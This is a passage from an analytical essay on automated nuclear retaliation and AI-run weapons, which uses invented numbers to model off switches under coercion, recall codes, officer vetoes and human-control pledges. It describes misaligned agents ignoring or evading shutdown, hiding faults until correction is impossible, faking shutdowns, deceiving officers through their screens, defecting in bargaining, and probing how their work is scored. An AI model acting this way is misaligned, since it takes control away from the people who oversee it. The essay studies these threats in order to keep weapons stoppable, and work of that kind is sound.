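Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list physical coercion and a second human among the complications they leave out. The following extension adds both, but it is only an illustration and its numbers are invented.

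The agent's proposed action is to stay armed. This is worth 100 to the owner if the agent is sound, because it prevents an attack, and costs her *L* if the agent is misaligned. Switching it off is worth 0. Left to herself, the owner presses the switch only if the agent is misaligned. With probability *c*, a coercer makes her press it in any case. If the agent starts out believing that it is misaligned with probability *m*, then after a press it should raise that probability to

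*m*/(*m* + *c*(1 − *m*)).

With *m* at 1 percent, the results are:

| Chance that a coercer forces a press | Chance that the agent is misaligned, given a press |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

If nobody is coercing the person who controls the off switch, pressing it proves that the agent is faulty. As coercion becomes more likely, a press becomes weaker evidence of a fault, until it is no evidence at all. Governments try to coerce each other in a military crisis, so a press is the weakest evidence of a fault just when the agent is most dangerous.

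The agent serves its owner best by obeying the press if *mL* is greater than 100*c*(1 − *m*). If *m* is 1 percent and *L* is 1,000, it should obey when the chance of coercion is below about 10 percent. If *L* is 10,000, it should always obey. An agent that correctly judged how much harm it could do would therefore often stop when told to, and the enemy could exploit this. A misaligned agent may also misjudge its own reliability. If *L* is 1,000 and it estimates *m* at 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, it will ignore the press once it thinks coercion is more than 0.1 percent likely.

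The better the agent's refusal works against coercion, the larger the share of refused orders that are sincere. If the enemy knows the agent ignores the switch, coercing the owner achieves nothing, and the chance of coercion might fall from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. Real faults would then account for 91 percent of presses instead of 9 percent, yet the agent would still ignore them. Its builders could not safely relax the rule, because coercion would start to work again.

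### How misalignment differs from a false alarm

A retaliation system that fires on a false warning is mistaken about one fact, which is whether an attack is under way. Correcting the sensor reading in time would have prevented the launch, and if the warning had been true, the system would have done what its owner wanted. Correct information doesn't fix a misaligned system, because the system would use it to pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

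A misaligned agent may also learn from attempts to stop it. Suppose the owner's first attempt has an even chance of success. If every later attempt has the same chance, independently of the others, the first ten will all fail only about 0.1 percent of the time. If the agent instead learns enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance, from 50 percent to 25 and then to 12.5, the first ten will all fail about 29 percent of the time, and further attempts will barely lower that figure.

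The fault may also stay hidden until it is too late to correct. Soares and colleagues mention that an agent might do what its programmers intended only until it was powerful enough to avoid correction. A government could then test its agent for years, remove the off switch and find the fault only afterwards. Nobody has shown that a military agent would do this, but if one did, removing the switch would make the fault permanent.

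The distinction matters less for a system that launches a whole nuclear arsenal at once, since a single false alarm could cause nearly all the damage the system is capable of. It matters more for drones, submersibles and cyberweapons, which can take thousands of smaller actions over several months.

### Where the argument is weaker

A relay that fires after five nuclear explosions has no goals, so it cannot be misaligned in this sense. Soares and colleagues point out that it is easy to program a simple agent to shut down at the press of a button. This becomes hard when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the button or manipulating the people who would press it. The owner of a sealed relay still can't stop a false launch, and Kahn rejected his Doomsday Machine as uncontrollable although it had no goals. But a relay does not look for ways around its owner, so a state determined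 to automate a threat has good reason to use the simplest machine that can carry it out. A simple machine is harder to use if the threat covers something like an invasion or a cyberattack, which takes judgement to recognise.

An agent can ignore threats and still follow orders, and it could safely obey its owner as long as the enemy couldn't coerce the owner. Perimeter came close to this arrangement, because once the General Staff were dead the enemy had nobody left to coerce. So the second claim in the argument largely fails for a threat that takes effect only after a decapitation strike, and the owner can keep an off switch until then. The claim still holds in disputes over borders and allies, where the leaders survive and can be coerced.

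Replacing Perimeter with an AI agent would weaken even this safeguard. A misaligned agent that gained launch authority whenever it lost contact with the General Staff would have a reason to cut the connection.

The owner can still try to stop the system by force. He knows where the bunkers are, controls the roads to them and may be able to cut off their power. He has a good chance against a fixed system that acts slowly, such as a minefield, but a much worse one against a submarine at sea or a bunker that his own engineers built to survive a nuclear strike. An armed agent might also treat his demolition team as enemy soldiers.

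The enemy might help stop the system, since it doesn't want to be the target of a malfunctioning weapon. *Thomas Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, an online discussion of the book, quotes Schelling's observation that when the time comes to decide whether to enforce a threat with vague limits, both sides share an interest in avoiding the consequences. But Schelling was describing a situation in which somebody still has to make that decision, and an irrevocable machine is meant to remove it. The shared interest may also not be enough, because a government that says its machine has gone wrong and asks its enemy to hold fire could be preparing an attack. To get help, it would have to reveal the machine's weak points, which the enemy might later use against the rest of the government's arsenal. The agent might also interpret the help as an attack and retaliate.

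### Would threats or offers have worked?

Making an agent indifferent to threats and offers takes little control away from its owner if a misaligned agent would have ignored them anyway. A threat works only if the owner can take away something the agent values. If the agent values only its mission, the only effective threat is to stop it, and an owner who could do that would not need to threaten. Telling the agent that he will destroy it in an hour might just make it act sooner.

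Offering the agent a reward to stop works only if it trusts the owner to keep his word. Suppose the agent expects to gain 60, on its own scale, by carrying on, and the owner offers it 80 to stop. It gains by accepting only if it thinks the owner is more than 75 percent likely to keep his word. But once it has stopped, the owner can reprogram it and give it nothing. The offer has the same credibility problem as a nuclear threat, because the owner will later have no reason to keep his promise.

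The owner has reason to doubt the agent's promises as well. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that misrepresent their position to secure an agreement, for example by claiming to have finished a job when they haven't. It also describes "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust and then defects when the stakes are highest. Researchers have observed bad-faith bargaining in simulated trading, which is very different from a military crisis, but a weapon that promises to stand down could deceive its owner in the same way.

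Bargaining could still work if the agent's mistaken goal is easy to satisfy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have mainly been trying to find out how a program would score their work, which OpenAI could easily have told them. An owner who could no longer give orders might at least gain time by offering to help the agent reach its goal. But the enemy could make offers to the same agent, and might be willing to offer more.

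## Designs and rules that keep a way to stop the system

An owner who may need to stop an automated weapon does better to build in a way to stop it than to bargain with it later. A small chance of retaliation is enough to deter state B, so state A can accept much less certain retaliation in return for a stopping mechanism that works. Engineers can put this mechanism in several places, and each placement prevents some failures, weakens the threat somewhat and gives the enemy something to exploit.

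### Activation that expires

A government can keep the system off in peacetime, switch it on in a crisis, and fit a timer that switches it off after three days unless the leaders renew it. Perimeter already needed the General Staff to activate it. The timer adds protection in case nobody switches the system off.

Limiting activation with a timer shortens the time in which a false trigger can do damage. Even if misleading signals are ten times as common in a crisis, activating the machine for ten days a year keeps the 50-year risk of a false launch to about 1.4 percent, compared with 4.9 percent if it is always on. A timer also helps with weapons that would otherwise stay active after the fighting ends. If the submersible in Leys's scenario had lost its authority to attack after ten days, it would not have sunk a cruiser during the ceasefire.

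If leaders must periodically renew the system's activation, an enemy can attack before they first activate it or wait for the activation to lapse. It can also threaten the leaders each time renewal is due. After a decapitation strike nobody can renew the activation, but retaliation takes only hours, so the timer would matter only if the enemy cut communications shortly before the activation expired and then waited. Leaders can make that harder by renewing at irregular times. An enemy who sees the system come on may also mistake it for preparation for a first strike, and leaders cannot easily remove that danger.

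If an AI agent runs the weapon, the timer has to be a separate device that cuts power to the launch circuits, because an agent that could reset its own timer could postpone its expiry indefinitely.

### Officers with the final decision

Perimeter placed duty officers between its sensors and its command rockets. With the invented numbers, officers who vetoed 95 percent of false triggers would cut the yearly chance of a false launch from 0.1 percent to 0.005 percent, and the 50-year risk from about 4.9 percent to about 0.25 percent (1 − 0.99995⁵⁰).

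Suppose the same officers would also refuse to act on many real attacks, so that the chance of retaliation drops to 60 percent. That is still far above the 1 percent needed to deter an attacker who stands to gain 10 or lose 990. But the required chance, *g*/(*g* + *L*), depends on the attacker's potential gain, *g*, and potential loss, *L*.

| Attacker | Gain if unpunished (*g*) | Loss if punished (*L*) | Chance of retaliation needed | Is 60% enough? |
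|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing a very severe threat | 10 | 990 | 1% | Yes |
| State B | 10 | 200 | 5% | Yes |
| Expects to fall unless it attacks | 500 | 990 | 34% | Yes |
| Expects destruction unless it attacks | 2,000 | 990 | 67% | No |
| Facing only a limited threat | 10 | 5 | 67% | No |

The officers also affect whether the machine is worth building. State A had no reason to build a sealed machine if its existing deterrent already kept the yearly chance of attack at 0.1 percent. With the officers, false launches add only 0.0075 a year to its expected losses, and the machine offsets this if it prevents about three in ten of the remaining attacks.

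This assumes that the attacker knows the officers would probably retaliate and takes the odds seriously. It also assumes that the officers, in a bunker during a crisis with no word from the capital, can recognise a false alarm. If they catch only half of the false triggers, the 50-year risk is about 2.5 percent.

More officers can help. Suppose three officers judge independently, and each catches 80 percent of false triggers and approves 95 percent of real ones. If a launch needs two approvals, together they catch about 90 percent of false triggers and approve 99 percent of real ones. If all three have to agree, they catch 99 percent of false triggers but approve only 86 percent of real ones. In practice, three officers watching the same screen tend to make the same mistake, so giving one of them a separate source of information may help more than adding a fourth officer.

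An enemy can broadcast to the officers in the bunker that the attack was an accident, or offer them immunity. But to cut the chance of retaliation from 60 percent to below 5 percent, the message would have to dissuade more than nine in ten of the officers who would otherwise have launched. The enemy also cannot buy a copy of an officer and test thousands of messages on him, as it could with a commercial AI model.

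A veto gives little protection against a misaligned agent that can launch without permission. If the agent bypasses the veto one time in ten, the yearly rate of false launches nearly triples, from 0.005 to 0.0145 percent. An agent trying to launch might also produce false triggers of its own, in which case the starting figure of 0.1 percent would no longer hold.

Requiring the officers' consent is safer. Their keys would close the circuit that carries the launch order, so the agent could recommend a launch but not carry one out. If the agent recommends retaliation 70 percent of the time and the officers approve 60 percent of those recommendations, the chance of retaliation is 42 percent, which is still above the 34 percent needed to deter a government that expects to fall. The agent could deceive the officers if it controlled everything on their screens, so they would need instruments that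 it cannot alter.

### Recall codes that no one person can use

If no minister can stop the system alone, the enemy gains less by capturing one. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes how to divide a code among several people so that any three can reconstruct it. The code is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives a different point elsewhere on the curve. Three of these points determine the parabola, and so the code. With the right kind of arithmetic, two points reveal nothing about the code, because every possible code still fits them.

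Suppose five people hold shares, any three of them can recall the system, and the enemy has an independent 20 percent chance of coercing each one. The enemy then has about a 6 percent chance of coercing at least three. If each holder is reachable 90 percent of the time in peacetime, the owner can assemble three about 99 percent of the time. If each has a 30 percent chance of surviving a strike, at least three survive about 16 percent of the time. The owner can therefore almost always recall the system in peacetime, when a fault is the most likely reason to do so, but usually cannot after a strike, when the enemy would want to exploit the recall.

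Sharing the code can also change whether an agent should obey. In the off-switch illustration with a coercer, an agent that could do damage of 1,000 should obey if the chance of coercion is below about 10 percent. It should therefore refuse when the code has one holder and the chance is 20 percent, but obey when the code is shared and the chance falls to 6 percent.

Sharing the stop code among five people assumes that each must be coerced separately. Kidnappers do have to catch the holders one by one, but a threat to destroy a city puts pressure on all five at once. Sharing the code also doesn't prevent leaders from stopping the system because they sincerely change their minds. In a dispute over an ally, all five are alive and may agree that stopping is wiser, and the enemy will expect this.

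Each holder could also have a duress code, which looks like the real one but signals to the system that someone is coercing the holder. If duress codes exposed 80 percent of coerced recalls, an apparently valid recall would have about a 47 percent chance of reflecting a real fault, compared with 5 percent for a single holder with no duress code. Duress codes work only if the holder still wants to resist. A president who gives in to save a city will use the real code because he wants the recall to work.

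A captor who knows about duress codes will demand proof that the system has shut down, so the system would have to fake a shutdown convincingly. Its owner could then no longer trust the display that reports real shutdowns. This ability would be dangerous in a misaligned agent, which could treat any unwelcome recall as a duress signal. A simple lock outside the agent should therefore check the codes.

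### Triggers that wait for explosions

A system that acts only after detecting nuclear explosions will not respond to false warnings of missiles in flight. Requiring several explosions in different places also keeps it from responding to one terrorist bomb or an accident with a single warhead. Ford (2026), a former senior American arms-control official, defends this general approach in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*. Ford argues that the important question is when a machine may act on its own and within what limits, and points out that even an old anti-tank mine explodes only under conditions that people set beforehand.

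The drawback is that the state has to absorb the first explosions. It may lose its leaders and some of its missiles, though according to accounts of Perimeter, that system was meant for this situation. An enemy that knows the system needs five explosions can also stay below the threshold by using four, or by killing the leadership with conventional weapons. Keeping the number secret makes this riskier for the enemy. If it thinks every number from one to ten is equally likely, it would expect four bombs to have a 40 percent chance of triggering retaliation.

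A third party could also exploit the trigger by setting off bombs to try to start a war between two others. Adding officers or a check for contact with the government reduces this risk. If the weapon uses an AI agent, a separate relay should count the explosions and keep the launch circuit disconnected until the count is high enough, because an agent that reads the sensors itself might misreport them.

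### Limits on what the system can destroy

A government could connect an automatic system to only a few weapons, so that a fault would do far less harm than one in Kahn's Doomsday Machine. The limit should be physical, such as a fixed number of missiles or too little fuel to reach a city. After the attack on Hugging Face, nobody should rely on an AI agent to obey a written limit. Physical limits suit missiles and drones better than cyberweapons, which may copy themselves.

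Retaliation that does less damage is a weaker deterrent. If it would do 20 units of damage to state B instead of 200, the chance of retaliation has to be 33 percent to deter an attack, and if it would do only 5, the chance has to be 67 percent. The enemy may accept the punishment to get what it wants. Limited systems therefore need to be more reliable, which leaves less room for officers to refuse.

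A small launch can also start a large war, because the limit applies only to the side that built it. If state B half of the time answers a limited false launch with its full arsenal, state A still loses at least 75 on average from the accident, half of what it would lose in a full nuclear war.

### Forces that can afford to wait

If a state's weapons will survive an attack, its leaders can take hours to decide and have little reason to hand the decision to a machine. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026), Daryl Kimball argues on similar grounds that the nuclear powers should move away from plans for prompt retaliation to reduce the risk of miscalculation.

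An enemy can respond by hunting the submarines. If three are at sea and each independently has a 90 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one survives is 99.9 percent. If better sensors cut each submarine's chance to 40 percent, the chance that at least one survives drops to 78 percent. That still deters state B, but the government might worry about losing its weapons before it can use them. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with the former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, raises the possibility that AI could make the oceans transparent, which would expose submarines.

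Secure submarines remove the need to act quickly, but they don't make leaders willing to retaliate. Still, they are the only one of these designs that gives a misaligned agent no authority.

### Committing to a signal and keeping the decision to fight

Another approach is to automate the signal instead of the violence. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) model a defender who holds something a challenger wants. The defender may turn out to be resolute, meaning it would rather fight than lose the prize, or weak, meaning it would back down. Only the defender learns which it is, and it can then send a costly signal before the challenger decides whether to attack.

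A defender can "burn money", for example on a large military exercise, and it can't recover that money whatever happens next. Or it can "burn bridges" by publicly staking its reputation on a threat. It then incurs a penalty, which political scientists call an audience cost, only if it is challenged and backs down.

Burning money is normally expensive because a weak defender would copy any cheap signal. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a weak defender values the prize at 0.8, and appearing resolute would deter two-thirds of challengers. Copying the signal is therefore worth 0.8 × 2/3, or about 0.53, to a weak defender, so a resolute defender has to burn that much to make copying unprofitable.

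If the defender instead commits to a signalling rule before it learns its own resolve, and the challenger can see the rule, a weak defender can no longer copy a resolute one. Their signals then only have to differ, so the resolute defender burns 0.1, the smallest amount available, and the challenger learns just as much as it would without the commitment.

The defender can also reverse the rule, burning money when it is weak and doing nothing when it is resolute. The reversed rule costs less than the original if the defender is more likely to be resolute than weak. With a 70 percent chance of being resolute, the reversed rule costs 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03 on average, compared with about 0.37 for burning money without a rule.

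Sawada and colleagues prove that a binding rule makes burning money more valuable to the defender without changing the probability of war. Compared with burning bridges, the rule also serves the defender better and makes war less likely if the defender cannot create audience costs large enough to rule out bluffing. If the defender can, burning bridges serves it better but may cause more wars by locking a weak defender into fighting. In the example, an audience cost of 1.02 is enough to lock it in. The results require a low enough signaling cost and certain technical conditions on how much challengers value the prize. Common distributions meet these conditions when that value is high compared with the cost of war.

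A government could bind itself by law or with an algorithm. Sawada and colleagues suggest automated systems that assess a state's resolve, choose a signal to match and send it, perhaps by issuing warnings that set off costly preparations, or by using up ammunition without hurting anyone. They see existing alert levels as a partial model. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Soviets would notice any lowering of the alert, though maintaining it was using up many spare parts.

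They leave government intervention in the algorithm for later work. A weak government would have a strong reason to intervene, especially under the reversed rule, which requires it to pay to announce that it will back down. An adversary who suspected a hidden override would trust the signal less. It is also unclear how an algorithm would measure resolve, which depends largely on what leaders are thinking. A false signal might invite or provoke an attack, but the algorithm's mistakes would do much less harm than a launcher's because people would still decide whether to fight.

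The scheme doesn't solve the original problem of nuclear retaliation, because it requires a defender who might prefer to fight, and state A never does. Sawada and colleagues note that burning money has no value for a defender who would always back down. Their rule is more useful in disputes over borders and allies, where a government's resolve is in doubt.

### What governments have promised

Most nuclear-armed states now say that people will control the use of their nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements.

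| State | Position on human control | Main statements |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and carrying out presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use | 2022, reaffirmed May 2026 |
| Britain | "Human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | June 2022 |
| France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions, in a joint paper with Britain and the United States | August 2022, cited again in 2026 |
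| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, affirmed with the United States | November 2024 |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" | 2026 |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons remain under human control | February 2026 |
| Pakistan | Supports meaningful human control over nuclear use and urges others to endorse it | Comment to the UN after December 2024 |

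The American promise covers the information that reaches a president as well as the launch, while the sentence Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on in November 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he would not call it an agreement, though he considered it a success that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting. McGuire recalled that when he proposed an American pledge in 2021, Pentagon officials wondered why anyone would let AI make such a decision. He also stressed that the promise was never meant to keep AI out of early warning.

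Russia used to be the exception among the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. Its report to the treaty's 2026 review conference comes closer to a pledge, but describes present practice and doesn't rule out automatic launch. In 2024, Russia told the UN that human control was an important constraint on military AI, but opposed terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because they lack a clear legal definition. The 2026 conference could have turned the national statements into a common text, but it ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

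American law is less strict than summaries of it suggest. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 says that AI "should" not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, which makes it a statement of policy rather than a ban. Read literally, the principle still counts against the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose, because a response that a president chose months earlier would go ahead without anyone acting. The Biden–Xi sentence is less clear, since one could call the president's advance choice a human decision.

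The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, doesn't fill the gap. DefenseScoop noted that the 2023 version did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that the United States advocates human "judgement" over the use of force with conventional weapons but accepts human "control" for nuclear decisions. A commander can exercise judgement when launching a drone swarm and still have no way to recall it.

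### Votes at the United Nations

In its nonbinding Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons, and invited them to report voluntarily on how they carry out these policies.

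The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the opponents included the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea. China, India and Pakistan abstained. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Britain, France and the United States voted against the text even though its central demand closely resembles their own promise.

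Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States objected to a broader resolution on military AI that year because it risked creating "a global governance regime". The same objection may explain its vote on the nuclear text. The broader resolution led to a first UN exchange of views on military AI, held in Geneva in June 2026, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). India kept its position on human control separate from its vote. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that in October 2026 India's delegate told the Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

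Talks on conventional autonomous weapons have produced even less. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but made no commitment to binding rules. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations. The forum works by consensus, so one government can block a decision, and campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for weakening this decision. The nuclear pledges also don't cover drones, submersibles or cyberweapons, the systems in which a misaligned agent would be hardest to contain.

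### Can anyone check the promises?

Governments must agree on what a pledge means before anyone can verify it. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about national positions or about terms such as "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control". According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to apply or enforce the principle. Vaddi adds that each country keeps secret how it integrates AI into its military.

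Even with better definitions, human control would be technically hard to verify. An inspector could watch two officers turn their keys, but couldn't prove that no other circuit led to the missiles. A state that claims it can't stop its system has the opposite problem, because it can't prove that it has no hidden override.

An officer may also be present without deciding carefully. Ford cites reports that operators of Project Maven, an American targeting program, could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, and that some users of an Israeli system acted as a "rubber stamp". Ford says he cannot judge whether these criticisms are fair. But a nuclear pledge that requires neither a minimum decision time nor a separate source of information would allow the same kind of rushed or automatic approval.

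Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He proposes a formal commitment by the nuclear powers, ideally a binding agreement, and technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak would be the opposite kind of commitment device from a dead hand, because it would make launching harder. Its owner could let foreigners examine at least part of it, because an enemy gains little by learning that a launch needs an extra human step.

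### What the promises give up

A government that keeps such a pledge cannot credibly threaten to let a computer decide. The survey experiments in Britain suggest that this weakens deterrence, but only slightly.

The pledges still allow retaliation after a decapitation strike. Letters of last resort, pre-delegation and a bunker whose officers have a real choice can all satisfy them. With officers who would retaliate 60 percent of the time, a state can deter most of the attackers in the invented examples. It loses more deterrence in limited disputes, where the required chance of retaliation is higher, but an automated nuclear threat would be most reckless in those disputes.

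### Would leaders refuse to delegate anyway?

Ford describes the Biden–Xi statement as "low-hanging fruit", because leaders are unlikely to hand a computer their most important decision. AI Frontiers similarly argues that elected politicians trust their own judgement and would face a public outcry if they did so, while authoritarian rulers guard their power even more closely. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decision-making.

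The evidence is reasonable for the decision to start a nuclear war, though secret projects might not appear in published requests. It is weaker for retaliation after the leader's death, because a dead leader has no power left to protect. A ruler who distrusts his generals might prefer to leave retaliation to a machine rather than a deputy. Ford himself names Perimeter as the counterexample and says he would not rule out anything from the North Koreans. However, Soviet planners rejected a fully automatic version without any international pledge requiring them to.

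Ford also sees a possible case for full autonomy once an all-out nuclear war has begun. He regards the task at that point, destroying the enemy's remaining weapons as fast as possible, as mostly mechanical, and he accepts that full autonomy would break with the Biden–Xi statement. The American pledge covers decisions to end nuclear use as well as to start it, and the part about ending it would matter most in such a war. If the surviving leaders on both sides agreed to a ceasefire, someone would still need a working way to stop the system.
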